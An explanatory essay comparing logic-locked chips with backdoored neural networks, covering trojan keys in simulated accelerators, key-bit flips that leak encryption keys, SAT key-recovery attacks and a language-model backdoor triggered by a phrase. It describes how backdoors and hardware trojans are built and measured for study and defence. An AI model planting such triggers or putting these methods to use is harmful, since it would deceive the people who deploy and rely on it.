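# Wrong keys in locked AI chips and backdoors in trained neural networks: how far the analogy holds

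## Locked chips, backdoored models and what a useful analogy must do

Logic locking is a way to protect the design of a computer chip. The designer adds circuitry so that the chip computes its intended function only when the correct secret key, a string of bits, is loaded. With a wrong key, the chip produces incorrect output for at least one input, and often for a great many.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only under a particular condition, such as a certain phrase in a text or a certain mark in a picture. On other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Although chip locks are meant to stop thieves rather than help attackers, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, found a wrong key that made a locked chip for running neural networks fail on one class of inputs and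 mostly work on the rest, much as a backdoored model does. Whether we can safely reason from locks to backdoors, or the reverse, depends on how each works.

### Why designers lock their chips

A factory for advanced chips is so expensive that many companies only design chips and pay an outside factory (a foundry) to make them. The foundry needs the complete design, and a skilled engineer can work back from the layout files to the netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) names three other parties a designer may have reason to distrust: the firm that combines bought-in blocks into a larger chip, the facility that tests and packages the product, and the customer, who can take the chip apart. Any of them might copy the design. A foundry might also build more chips than the designer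 ordered and sell the surplus cheaply on the grey market.

The designer cannot hide the layout from the foundry but can hide the key. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The design house locks the circuit, generates the layout of the locked version and sends it to the foundry without the key. After the foundry makes and returns the chips, the design house stores the key in each chip's tamper-proof memory. The chips then work and can be sold. A foundry that makes extra chips cannot activate them, so according to Aksoy and colleagues, overproduction is futile unless the foundry discovers the key. That conclusion assumes that a chip with a wrong key is worthless, which is doubtful for point-function locking, because each wrong key corrupts the output for only one or a few input patterns.

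Locking attracted researchers because, at least in principle, it can prevent piracy by all four parties. Tan and colleagues compared it with four other protections. Split manufacturing, which divides the work between factories, can stop only the foundry, camouflaged gates stop only the end user, and watermarks stop nobody. In practice, attackers have broken many of the published locking schemes. Tan and colleagues found the evaluations hard to compare because researchers chose different circuits and key lengths and gave an attack anything from seconds to days to succeed. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) lists further drawbacks: the added gates take up silicon, and under many traditional schemes an attacker who obtains the key may recover the complete design.

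### A lock with one gate

The simplest lock needs one extra XOR gate. The gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only when they differ, so it passes one bit through unchanged when the other is 0 and flips it when the other is 1.

Suppose a designer wants to protect a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs a and b are both 1. The designer cuts the wire that carries a, inserts an XOR gate there and connects the XOR gate's second input to a key bit k. The locked circuit computes (a XOR k) AND b. The right key is k = 0, because it leaves a unchanged.

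| a | b | Intended output | Output with k = 0 (right key) | Output with k = 1 (wrong key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the wrong key, the XOR gate always flips a, but the circuit gives the wrong answer only on the two inputs where b is 1. When b is 0, the answer is still right because an AND gate with a 0 on one wire outputs 0 regardless of the other wire. Which inputs go wrong therefore depends on the surrounding logic as well as on the key.

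Designers also use XNOR gates, which output 1 when the two bits agree, so that the harmless key bit is 1 instead of 0. The basic example in *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* has one gate of each type in a selector, a small circuit that passes on one of two signals, and its right key is 0 and 1. The AND gate can take the same pair. With an XOR gate on wire a and an XNOR gate on wire b, the circuit computes (a XOR k₀) AND (b XNOR k₁), and the right key is k₀ = 0, k₁ = 1. Three wrong keys remain, and they do different damage:

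- k₀ = 1, k₁ = 1 corrupts the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1);
- k₀ = 0, k₁ = 0 corrupts (1, 0) and (1, 1);
- k₀ = 1, k₁ = 0 corrupts (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Choosing a wrong key thus also means choosing which inputs fail, within limits that the circuit sets. In this example, every wrong key gives the wrong output for (1, 1). A key of m bits has 2^m possible values, so the choice grows quickly with key length. Researchers commonly test keys of 64 or 128 bits. A trojan key is a wrong key that someone has chosen because its errors serve an attacker.

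Both examples are combinational circuits, whose output depends only on the present input. Many chips also contain memory. Tan and colleagues describe locks for these chips that add states and transitions, so a chip without the key can enter states where it does nothing useful. For such a chip, "an input" has to mean a sequence of inputs.

### Accelerators and the networks they run

An accelerator is a chip built to run neural networks quickly and with little power. Its designers need to know what arithmetic a network requires, and most of it is repeated multiplication and addition. A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

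output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.25, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.25. This f leaves positive sums unchanged, so the activation is also 0.25. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the last produces a score for each class, such as each type of road sign. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights and biases so that the network answers correctly on a large number of examples.

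There are two ways to disturb such a neuron. One is to change a weight. If the weight of −1 were −2, the sum in the example would fall to −0.75 and the activation to zero. The other is to leave the weights alone and disturb the arithmetic. If the circuit that multiplies 0.5 by 2 returned 3 instead of 1, the activation would rise from 0.25 to 2.25. Backdoor training changes the weights, while a wrong key in a locked accelerator disturbs the arithmetic. In both cases, later layers receive only the resulting activation.

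Accelerators are natural candidates for locking because their designs are valuable and often stolen. General-purpose processors suit neural networks poorly, as Xu and colleagues explain, so companies design custom chips for the particular networks they intend to run. The weights are data loaded afterwards, and the person who loads them may be a customer who had no part in designing or making the chip.

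### Triggers and payloads

Every backdoor has a trigger, the condition that activates the hidden behaviour, and a payload, the behaviour itself. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example with images under *backdoor pattern*. An attacker tampers with a model's training so that adding a square of white pixels (the trigger) to a picture makes the model output a particular label (the payload). This is targeted misclassification because the attacker chooses the label. In untargeted misclassification, the model may put the affected pictures in any wrong class.

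Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built an example with text. Khilar trained a small language model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, the model should still answer Lima. But in some of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the answer agreed with the user. The trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito when the phrase comes first. The phrase is the trigger, and the payload is agreement with the user, which is a rule of behavior rather than a fixed answer like the label in the image example.

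Khilar measured the result with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, which here means that the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. It is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for these models with or without a well-hidden backdoor. Neither number isolates false activation, in which the hidden behaviour appears on an input without the trigger. If a model wrongly agreed with the user on a few ordinary questions, its clean accuracy would fall slightly, but the owner might not notice because the model already gets about one question in eight wrong.

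Hardware engineers used the same two terms, trigger and payload, for a sabotaged circuit. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip, and *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a simple one that steals information. A few added gates check the chip's inputs for one rare combination of bits, which is the trigger. When it arrives, a switch connects sensitive data to an output pin, where the attacker can read it. This leak is the payload. A tester that tries a million combinations a second needs up to 72 minutes to find a 32-bit trigger, and could need more than half a million years to find a 64-bit one. A functional test on ordinary inputs therefore has almost no chance of activating the trojan.

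*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts hardware trojans by their effects into four groups: those that change what the circuit computes, those that leak information, those that stop the circuit working and those that slow it down. An attacker can insert a trojan at almost any stage, from specification to manufacturing. Locking was supposed to make this harder. Attackers want to hide trojans among signals that seldom change, and Tan and colleagues explain that key gates alter how often signals change in a way attackers cannot predict without the key.

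### Functional divergence

Comparing the failures of locked chips and altered models requires a common measure. One candidate is functional divergence, the set of inputs on which two versions of a system give different outputs.

For a chip, let F(x) be the intended output on input x and F_L(x, k) the output of the locked circuit under key k. With the right key k∗ the two agree everywhere:

F_L(x, k∗) = F(x) for every input x.

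The divergence of a key k is the set on which they disagree:

D(k) = { x : F_L(x, k) ≠ F(x) }.

D(k∗) is empty, and k is a wrong key exactly when D(k) is not empty. In the one-gate lock, D(1) contains the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). In *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, a survey of hardware security, Karimian (2026) calls the fraction of all inputs that are in D(k) the output corruptibility. For k = 1 in the one-gate lock, it is 2/4. Karimian recommends reporting the lowest value over all wrong keys alongside the average, because a high average can conceal a wrong key that leaves the chip mostly usable, and an attacker needs only one such key.

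Corruptibility gives every possible input equal weight, but a chip in use receives some inputs more often than others. If b is 1 only 1% of the time, the one-gate lock with the wrong key gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, although its corruptibility is still one half. If b is always 1, every answer is wrong. The observed error rate depends on both D(k) and the stream of inputs, so a tester who knows only the error rate knows rather little about D(k).

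For a model, let M(x; W) be the output on input x with the original weights W, and let W′ be the altered weights. Then

D = { x : M(x; W′) ≠ M(x; W) }.

The definition depends on what counts as the "output". If it means the raw scores, then almost any retraining will change almost every score slightly, and D will include nearly all inputs. It is more useful to compare the final class or, for a language model, the answer it gives with random word choice turned off. We can check all four inputs of the toy circuit, but there are far too many possible pictures or prompts to check them all. A model's owner can only test a sample, which will reveal a backdoor only if some of its inputs contain the trigger. Both chips and models need a reference design, a trusted version of the system to compare with the suspect copy.

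A wrong key makes a locked accelerator diverge at two levels. It corrupts some of the values that pass through a locked module, such as one multiplier, and those values form the module's set D(k). The user cares about a different set, the pictures whose labels change. A picture may send a corrupted value through the multiplier and still keep its label, because the affected neuron contributes too little to the final scores to change their order. So a small D(k) may change no labels, or it may change the label of every picture that produces a corrupted value.

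Divergence also doesn't capture everything an attacker might do. A trojan that only slows the chip changes no outputs, so its D is empty. With Khilar's backdoor, an input can contain the trigger and activate the payload, yet need not belong to D. If the user gives the trigger phrase and then suggests Lima, the right answer, the model agrees, as the backdoor requires, and is still correct. In a working backdoor, the triggered inputs and the divergent inputs overlap heavily but are not identical.

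### What makes an analogy useful

An argument from analogy starts from features that two systems share and concludes that a further feature of one, the source, probably belongs to the other, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* traces much of the vocabulary to Keynes in 1921. The known similarities are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the features that nobody has yet compared are the neutral analogy. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the further one, and she ruled out any analogy in which a known difference touches something essential. On her view, the comparison of heat to a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved. Her conditions are probably too strict, because Benjamin Franklin had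 good reason to propose testing whether metal points attract lightning as they attract laboratory electricity, even though he knew of no causal link between that property and the twelve he had listed as common to both. Merely counting similarities is too lax. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same formal rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, but nobody should expect equal segments to gather in groups because swans of one colour do. The encyclopedia entry also presents a proposal by Paul Bartha that avoids both faults by stating exactly which connection in the source the argument depends on, and then looking for a critical disanalogy, a difference that breaks that connection in the target.

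We can test the analogy between locks and backdoors by taking a fact that researchers have established about one, working out what it would lead a sensible person to expect of the other, and checking whether that expectation is correct. The analogy is useful if it is, and misleading otherwise. This kind of inference is a large part of what analogies are for. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes them as shared systems of relations that invite people to project conclusions from one case to another. People can project conclusions between chips and models in either direction, and the result can differ from one fact to the next, so there need not be a single answer to whether the analogy is good.

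A correct prediction does little to show that an analogy is useful if everyone would have made the same prediction without it. For example, a locked circuit with a given wrong key makes the same error each time it receives the same input. The analogy suggests that a backdoored image classifier will also repeat its errors. It normally will, but so will any fixed function, so we learn nothing about backdoors from this comparison.

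The definition of divergence gives a case where the expectation carried over from chips to models fails. On a locked chip, every input in D(k) is an error, because F is by definition what the designer intended. In a model, an input on which the altered weights disagree with the original ones is not always an error, because the original weights don't define correct behavior as a chip's specification does. For example, Khilar's training also taught the model to keep to the right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Wherever the original model would have given in, the two versions disagree because the altered one is right.

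## What wrong keys did in two locked systems

Two groups of researchers have studied what an attacker could gain by running a locked system with a wrong key. Xu and colleagues simulated locked accelerators and looked for keys that would make an image classifier fail on one class of pictures. In *Exploiting the Lock*, Reimann, Madhukumar Variyar and colleagues (2024) took a locked processor already on sale and changed its key one bit at a time. Only Xu and colleagues were trying to imitate a backdoor. The processor experiment provides a useful contrast by showing what wrong keys do when nobody has chosen them for a particular effect.

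### A foundry that sells chips with the wrong key

In Xu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a foundry making a locked accelerator for a design house. Unlike an ordinary pirate, it does not need the right key. It loads a trojan key into surplus chips and sells them on the grey market, where they pass for normal accelerators because they mostly work.

The foundry has the locked netlist but no training data, and it can buy an activated chip on the open market to see the correct outputs. The end user or a distributor may load the model after the sale, or the foundry may do so if it has obtained a copy. In each case the weights stay as their owner trained them, so a customer who inspects only the model file will find nothing wrong.

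An attacker who cannot retrain the network cannot teach it to react to a new mark or phrase, so the trigger has to be something the network can already distinguish. Xu and colleagues used a whole class of inputs. Their two examples of the harm this could do are a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and a face-recognition system that lets the wrong person in. Mistaking a stop sign for anything else may endanger the car, so untargeted misclassification is enough. An intruder needs the system to mistake him for someone it should admit, so it matters which wrong identity the system assigns.

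### Three simulated accelerators

Xu and colleagues tested the idea in software, without a physical chip, on three networks. The smallest was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The other two, ResNet18 and ResNeXt29, were larger convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at many positions in a picture. Both were trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

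In each accelerator, Xu and colleagues locked a single hardware neuron, the circuit that carries out a neuron's arithmetic, and had it compute one randomly chosen neuron of the network. With a wrong key, the lock introduced a large error into the neuron's activation whenever the activation fell within a narrow range, and the key determined where that range lay. They then searched the possible keys for one that harmed a chosen class, repeating the search for two randomly selected classes, 1 and 6, on each of the three networks.

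The table shows the resulting change in accuracy for each class, in percentage points, compared with the same network on an unlocked accelerator. Bold marks the chosen class. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published figures.

| Class | MLP, 1 chosen | MLP, 6 chosen | ResNet18, 1 chosen | ResNet18, 6 chosen | ResNeXt29, 1 chosen | ResNeXt29, 6 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
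| 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −5.2 | +1.7 | −4.5 | +0.9 |
| 1 | **−37.4** | −0.6 | **−50.6** | +0.4 | **−69.5** | −0.6 |
| 2 | −3.1 | −3.9 | −0.1 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −4.0 |
| 3 | −3.6 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −2.2 | +0.5 | −5.9 |
| 4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −4.9 | −0.4 | −5.3 |
| 5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | **−41.9** | −0.9 | **−65.0** | +0.4 | **−78.6** |
| 7 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
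| 8 | +0.6 | −7.4 | −3.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| 9 | −22.0 | +14.3 | −7.5 | −1.2 | −5.0 | +0.3 |
| Mean of the other nine | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Mean of all ten | −6.5 | −4.1 | −7.3 | −7.9 | −8.5 | −9.4 |

In all six cases, corrupting one neuron lowered accuracy most for the chosen class, and the drop was larger on the larger networks. On ResNeXt29, the two chosen classes lost 69.5 and 78.6 points, about 74 on average, while the others lost an average of 1.7.

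Wrong keys were much less selective in the smallest network. The key meant to harm the ones also lowered accuracy on the nines by 22 points, more than half the loss on the ones. The key that harmed the sixes lowered accuracy on the eights by 7.4 points and raised it on the nines by 14.3. The average change across the other nine classes is close to zero for that key only because gains and losses cancel. The 14.3-point gain also means that the unlocked network recognised at most 85.7% of the nines, so it was already poor at recognising that digit, and the corrupted neuron happened to help.

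On the photographs, the side effects fell mainly on classes that look like the chosen one. When cars (class 1 in the usual CIFAR10 numbering) were the chosen class, the side effects in both networks were largest for trucks (class 9) and aeroplanes (class 0). When frogs (class 6) were chosen, the side effects in ResNeXt29 were largest for cats, deer and birds. This suggests that the keys disrupt features that are common in the chosen class and also present in some similar classes, though Xu and colleagues did not examine the pictures to check.

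If none of a picture's activations fall inside the band, the picture gets the same label as it would on an unlocked chip. ResNeXt29 lost 69.5 points on cars, so at least 69.5% of the car pictures must have produced a value inside the band and triggered the lock. Xu and colleagues do not give the band's width or the key's length, so it is hard to judge how closely their simulated lock resembles a strict point-function lock.

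In another experiment, several neurons shared the locked circuit, as they do in real accelerators that reuse hardware. In the MLP, going from one neuron to two increased the errors on other classes. In ResNeXt29, three or five neurons gave the same result as one, with a loss of 74 points in the chosen class and 1.7 elsewhere. These figures favor an attacker, but Xu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied with the choice of locked neuron, and their random choice may have been lucky.

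### The attacker could hardly choose the wrong answer

Xu and colleagues tried to let an attacker choose the network's answer, but the experiment mostly failed. A reader could easily conclude otherwise, because they describe their result as a backdoor in the style of a neural trojan, and their opening example has one person's face recognised as another's.

They used ResNet18, the same two chosen classes, and two answers the attacker might want, class 0 and class 9. The table compares how often pictures from the chosen class received the wanted answer under a key that only caused errors and under a key selected to steer errors toward that answer.

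| Chosen class | Wanted answer | Without steering | With steering | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cars) | 0 (aeroplanes) | 4.4% | 4.5% | +0.1 |
| 1 (cars) | 9 (trucks) | 12.6% | 14.5% | +1.9 |
| 6 (frogs) | 0 (aeroplanes) | 6.0% | 5.9% | −0.1 |
| 6 (frogs) | 9 (trucks) | 5.6% | 8.3% | +2.7 |

The average gain was 1.15 points, and in one of the four cases the answer the attacker wanted became slightly less common. Even in the best case, more than 90% of the frogs got some other label. The attacker could therefore choose which class was misclassified but had almost no control over which wrong labels it received.

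Xu and colleagues say this is because the key determines when an error occurs but not how large it is, so the attacker cannot adjust the error to produce a particular answer. Suppose a picture of a car gets scores of 5 for car, 4 for truck and 1 for aeroplane, and the locked neuron feeds straight into these scores with weights of −1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. If the lock adds 2 to the neuron's activation, the scores become 3, 4 and 2, and the network answers "truck". For "aeroplane" to win, the lock would have to add more than 6. The key can determine whether this picture receives the error, but the lock's design fixes the amount added at 2, and training has fixed the weights.

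The explanation is plausible, although Xu and colleagues did not test it separately. It also fits the errors that occurred without steering. Cars were most often misread as trucks, frogs and ships, and frogs as cats and birds, but no single wrong answer accounted for more than 13.1% of the images in either class. A corrupted activation seems to lower the right class's ranking, so the network picks whichever class had scored nearly as high.

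Under the keys that only caused errors, ResNet18 still labelled 47.3% of the cars and 32% of the frogs correctly. If membership of the chosen class counts as the trigger, the payload appeared for 53% of the cars and 68% of the frogs. These attack success rates include the 2% or 3% that the network would have got wrong anyway. Khilar's trained backdoor came close to 100%. For the traffic sign, failure on half the pictures would be bad enough. The intruder at the door gains little, because he cannot count on being mistaken for anyone in particular.

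### How visible the failure is

Hidden behaviour is only hidden if the owner's usual tests miss it. Consider a test with ten equally common classes, one of which loses 74 points while the rest lose 1.7 on average, as on ResNeXt29. The fall in overall accuracy is

0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 7.4 + 1.53 ≈ 8.9 points.

A buyer who expected 95% accuracy would measure about 86%. On a thousand test pictures, chance usually moves the result by only about one point, so this buyer would notice the drop. A buyer who didn't know the network's normal accuracy might accept 86%.

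Counting the errors in each class removes the doubt. Accuracy on frogs fell by 78.6 points, so it can be no higher than 21.4%, and a buyer who tried twenty pictures of frogs would expect at most about four right answers. The buyer wouldn't need special equipment or any suspicion, since any sensible test set for a ten-class network contains all ten classes. But the test set normally won't contain the white square or odd phrase that activates a trained backdoor.

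Overall accuracy is a weaker guide when the chosen class is a small part of the test. If there were a hundred equally common classes, and accuracy still fell by 74 points on the chosen class and 1.7 on the others, overall accuracy would fall by 0.01 × 74 + 0.99 × 1.7 ≈ 2.4 points, mostly because of the side effects on the other classes. The class-by-class count would still show the 74-point fall. Xu and colleagues concede that a trigger consisting of an entire class has limited stealth.

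### Other locks and deeper networks

Xu and colleagues also note that they simulated only one kind of lock and that their networks were shallow by the standards of the field. Other kinds of lock distribute their errors differently, which could make trojan keys more or less effective. In a deeper network, a single neuron probably matters less, but the accelerator is also likely to run many neurons through each locked circuit, so Xu and colleagues do not predict whether trojan keys would work better or worse.

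The 2023 experiments do not report what an ordinary wrong key does, but research on locks as a protection gives some idea. In *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) locked the multiplier of a simulated 32-bit processor and ran image classifiers on it with approximate keys, which are wrong keys that give the right output for most inputs. The locks that best resist key recovery corrupt few inputs, and neural networks tolerate small errors well. To cause a visible drop in accuracy on the most tolerant networks, the designers had to accept a lock that a standard key-recovery attack could break within minutes. A lock that leaves accuracy intact fails its designer, because a pirate with a wrong key has a usable chip. The foundry in the 2023 scenario also wants a usable chip, but one whose failures are concentrated in one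 class, and the search had to find a key that produces that pattern.

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found the same tolerance in four large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first tried an older lock in which each key bit decides whether to flip the sign of a value inside one neuron. They locked between 256 and 8,192 neurons, but in most configurations ten random keys made the models only slightly worse on average. They then tried their own lock, LLA, which uses the key to shuffle the activations of neurons that produce abnormally large values. Models depend heavily on a few such values, and with this lock random wrong keys made all four models unusable in every configuration.

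This partly supports the guess that a single neuron matters less in a larger network. The guess seems right for a neuron picked at random but wrong for a few critical ones. When Li and colleagues locked other neurons instead of the critical ones, a hundred random keys did minimal damage. The comparison also supports the caution about other kinds of lock: if every wrong key ruins the model, an attacker has no trojan key to find. But random samples cannot show that every wrong key ruins the model. Ten or even a hundred keys are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and would almost certainly miss a rare key that spares most inputs. Li and colleagues measured general ability and did not look for failures confined to one kind of input.

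### A commercial processor with one key bit changed

The MiG-V ("Made in Germany RISC-V") is a processor from Hensoldt Cyber for high-security uses. Reimann and colleagues describe it as the first commercially available logic-locked processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Its lock has a 1,024-bit key and uses XOR and XNOR gates placed at random in eleven security-critical modules, much like the one-gate lock but on a large scale. The lock is mainly meant to keep a foundry from inserting hardware trojans.

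Reimann and colleagues tested a real chip on an evaluation board. They flipped one key bit, started the processor, ran four cryptographic programs and compared the output with that of the correctly keyed chip. Then they restored the bit and did the same with the next, until they had tried all 1,024.

| Result of flipping one key bit | Share of the 1,024 bits |
|---|---|
| No connection to the debugger, so no program could be loaded | 44% |
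| Debugger connected, but no output on the terminal | 20% |
| Output of at least one program changed | 8% |
| No noticeable change in any of the four programs | 28% |

The paper also reports a 64% rate of lost communication with the processor, which is the sum of the 44% and the 20%. About eight in nine of the bits that had any visible effect cut off communication, which makes the chip useless to an attacker who wants its owner to keep trusting it.

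The 8% is 87 bits. With 27 of them, the four programs could still print fixed text but not their results. Two of the 87 had a worse effect on ChaCha, a program that encrypts data with a 256-bit key of its own. Flipping one put half of that encryption key into the program's output, and flipping the other put the whole key there. The processor still started normally after the flip that exposed the whole key.

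These leaks resemble a backdoor in that the chip runs but reveals a secret in particular circumstances. However, nobody designed them or searched for them with a target in mind. They were two of 1,024 results, and Reimann and colleagues recognised them by reading through the altered outputs. In a neural network, the comparable event would be random damage to a weight that happened to produce a useful backdoor.

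The attacker also needs a way to switch to the wrong key. On the evaluation board, a new key takes effect only when the processor restarts, and the researchers expect high-security products to restrict access to the key further. To show that an attacker could get around these limits, they built a copy of the processor on a reprogrammable chip and added a hardware trojan that could replace the right key with a wrong one during operation and restore it afterwards. Changing the key then works like a trigger, whereas the foundry's accelerators hold their wrong key from the day they are sold.

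The results probably differ partly because a processor depends on each instruction being right, while a network adds up many small contributions and can absorb a bad one. But the two locks also differed, and so did the way the researchers obtained the keys. Reimann and colleagues tried only the 1,024 keys that differ from the right one by one bit, out of 2^1024 − 1 other values. They warn that combinations of flips may behave differently and that their manual review could have missed leaks. The 28% of keys that caused no noticeable change may also include some that damage something the four programs never use.

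### Later work on both results

Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the processor study, extended it to other circuits in *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* and replaced the manual review with an automated check. For each secret bit in five cryptographic designs, they checked whether any input could carry it to an output. Before locking, no input could do so. They then applied three published locking schemes. Two of these place their gates partly at random, so for those two they generated 1,000 locked versions of each design at each key size.

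All three schemes introduced leaks, but to very different degrees. Under EPIC, which inserts XOR and XNOR gates at random, an attacker who could change only the locking key could expose up to 73.83% of an encryption key. Under D-MUX, which adds switches between signals, the highest figure was 25%. ASSURE, which locks a design at an earlier, more abstract stage, was relatively safe against changes to the locking key alone, but could leak everything if the attacker also controlled all the other inputs. The circuit's design mattered as much as the locking scheme, and two of the five circuits did not leak at all under ASSURE. When the checking software timed out, the researchers counted the bit as safe, so the true figures may be higher.

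This makes it less likely that the MiG-V leaks are peculiar to one product. However, the researchers analysed circuit designs rather than running programs on a finished chip, so they did not repeat the original experiment.

The accelerator result has had less support. Both papers from the Aachen team cite it as a case in which locking served as a backdoor, but neither repeats any part of the experiment. Michael Zuzak, who co-wrote the accelerator paper, lists his group's publications up to 2025 on the project page *Design Space Modeling for Logic Obfuscation to Enable System-Wide Security*, and none published after that paper is about trojan keys. Another group may have tried the experiment, but no replication or published reply seems to have appeared, so the 74-point figure is still based on one set of simulations with two chosen classes.

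## The case for the analogy: rare errors hidden behind normal behaviour

The comparison between hidden faults in chips and in neural networks is older than the accelerator experiments and did not originally involve locks. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) compared backdoored networks with sabotaged circuits. The comparison came to include locks later, after designers had made wrong keys cause errors on so few inputs that a chip with a wrong key behaved almost like a chip with a trojan.

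### A network bought from a stranger

Liu, Xie and Srivastava considered a company that buys a trained network because training its own would take too long. The vendor has taught the network an extra function. In their example, a network that recognises faces for an access-control system also accepts the face of a spy. The company can test the network only with the kind of pictures it expects the network to receive. The spy's face is not among them, so the tests don't reveal the extra function. The researchers called such a function a neural trojan, another name for a backdoor.

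The experiment used ten backdoored networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST. Their training data contained 60,000 ordinary digits and 864 pictures of a 4 printed in computer fonts. The "attacker" chose the label for the printed fours, a different one for each network. An eleventh network, trained without the printed fours, served as the comparison. The ten networks gave new pictures of printed fours the attacker's label 99.2% of the time on average. (For one network that label was 4, so its hidden function was harmless.) On ordinary handwriting, the ten networks averaged 97.77% accuracy and the clean one 97.97%, a difference of 20 pictures in 10,000. Wrong keys in the largest locked accelerator lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

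The paper gives two reasons for calling neural trojans analogous to hardware trojans. First, the altered system works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, so D is small and testing alone is unlikely to expose the trojan. Second, when a rare condition activates the trojan, the system's behaviour differs substantially from the clean version's, so the errors inside D are serious.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava also named two differences. First, a neural network only approximates the right answer and its users tolerate occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer is not in itself a sign of sabotage. Their clean network misread about 200 of the 10,000 test digits. Second, the buyer cannot train an equivalent network and so has no trusted copy, which engineers call a "golden chip".

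Both differences make a network harder to check than a chip. They limit what a defender can borrow from chip testing, but they strengthen the analogy's warning about hidden errors. If a trojan can stay hidden in a chip, where any departure from the design is a fault, it should be easier to hide one in a network, which makes mistakes anyway. Whether the buyer lacks a trusted copy depends on how they got the network. A company that adapts a published model can keep the original as a reference design.

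### Finding the key by elimination

With early locks, a wrong key usually produced wrong outputs for many inputs. Designers wanted this because it left a pirate with a useless chip, but it also helped attackers work out the correct key. In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (2015), Subramanyan, Ray and Malik recovered keys with a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The attacker needs the locked netlist and one working chip, which anyone may be able to buy.

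The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. At least one of those keys must be wrong. The attacker feeds this distinguishing input to the working chip, notes the correct output and rules out every key that would have produced a different one. They repeat this with the remaining keys until the solver can find no more distinguishing inputs. All the keys that are left then give the same output on every input. The right key is one of them, so any of them will unlock the chip.

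The attack can finish quickly on the lock with one XOR and one XNOR gate around an AND gate. The right key is (0, 1), and each of the three wrong keys corrupts the input (1, 1) and one other input. If the solver chooses (1, 1) first, the working chip outputs 1 while all three wrong keys would give 0, so one query is enough. If it starts with (0, 0), it eliminates only the key (1, 0). The attack takes three queries at worst, and an average of 2.25 if the attacker picks at random among the distinguishing inputs.

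IIT Kanpur's *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, an account by Subramanyan, explains that designers had invented simpler schemes because a proper cipher would take up too much of the chip. This left them exposed to the attack, which fully unlocked many circuits, including some whose area the lock had increased by 50%. Tan and colleagues call the attack a watershed for the field.

### Locks whose wrong keys almost never fail

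A designer can resist the attack by making each query slow or by making each query rule out very few keys. The first approach usually requires a lot of extra circuitry. The second led to point-function locking, named after functions that output 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) describes SARLock, a 2016 scheme in which each wrong key corrupts the output for only one input pattern.

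Suppose the AND gate had a lock of this kind, again with the right key (0, 1). Each wrong key would fail only on the input identical to it, so the key (0, 0) would fail only on the input (0, 0). Querying each of these three inputs would eliminate one key, so the attacker would need all three queries, in any order. With a 20-bit key and a 20-bit input, the attacker would need 2^20 − 1 queries, which is more than a million, and each bit added to both would roughly double the number.

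In their 2021 paper on locking a processor's multiplier, Liu and colleagues gave this trade-off a general form. Let γ be the fraction of inputs that a wrong key corrupts, averaged over all wrong keys. It is also the fraction of wrong keys that an input exposes, averaged over all inputs, because both averages count the same pairs of keys and inputs. An average query therefore eliminates at most a fraction γ of the wrong keys, and the expected number of queries is at least

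1/γ.

In the two-gate lock, each wrong key corrupts half the inputs, so the bound is two queries, slightly below the actual average of 2.25. If each wrong key corrupts one input in 2^20, the bound is about a million queries.

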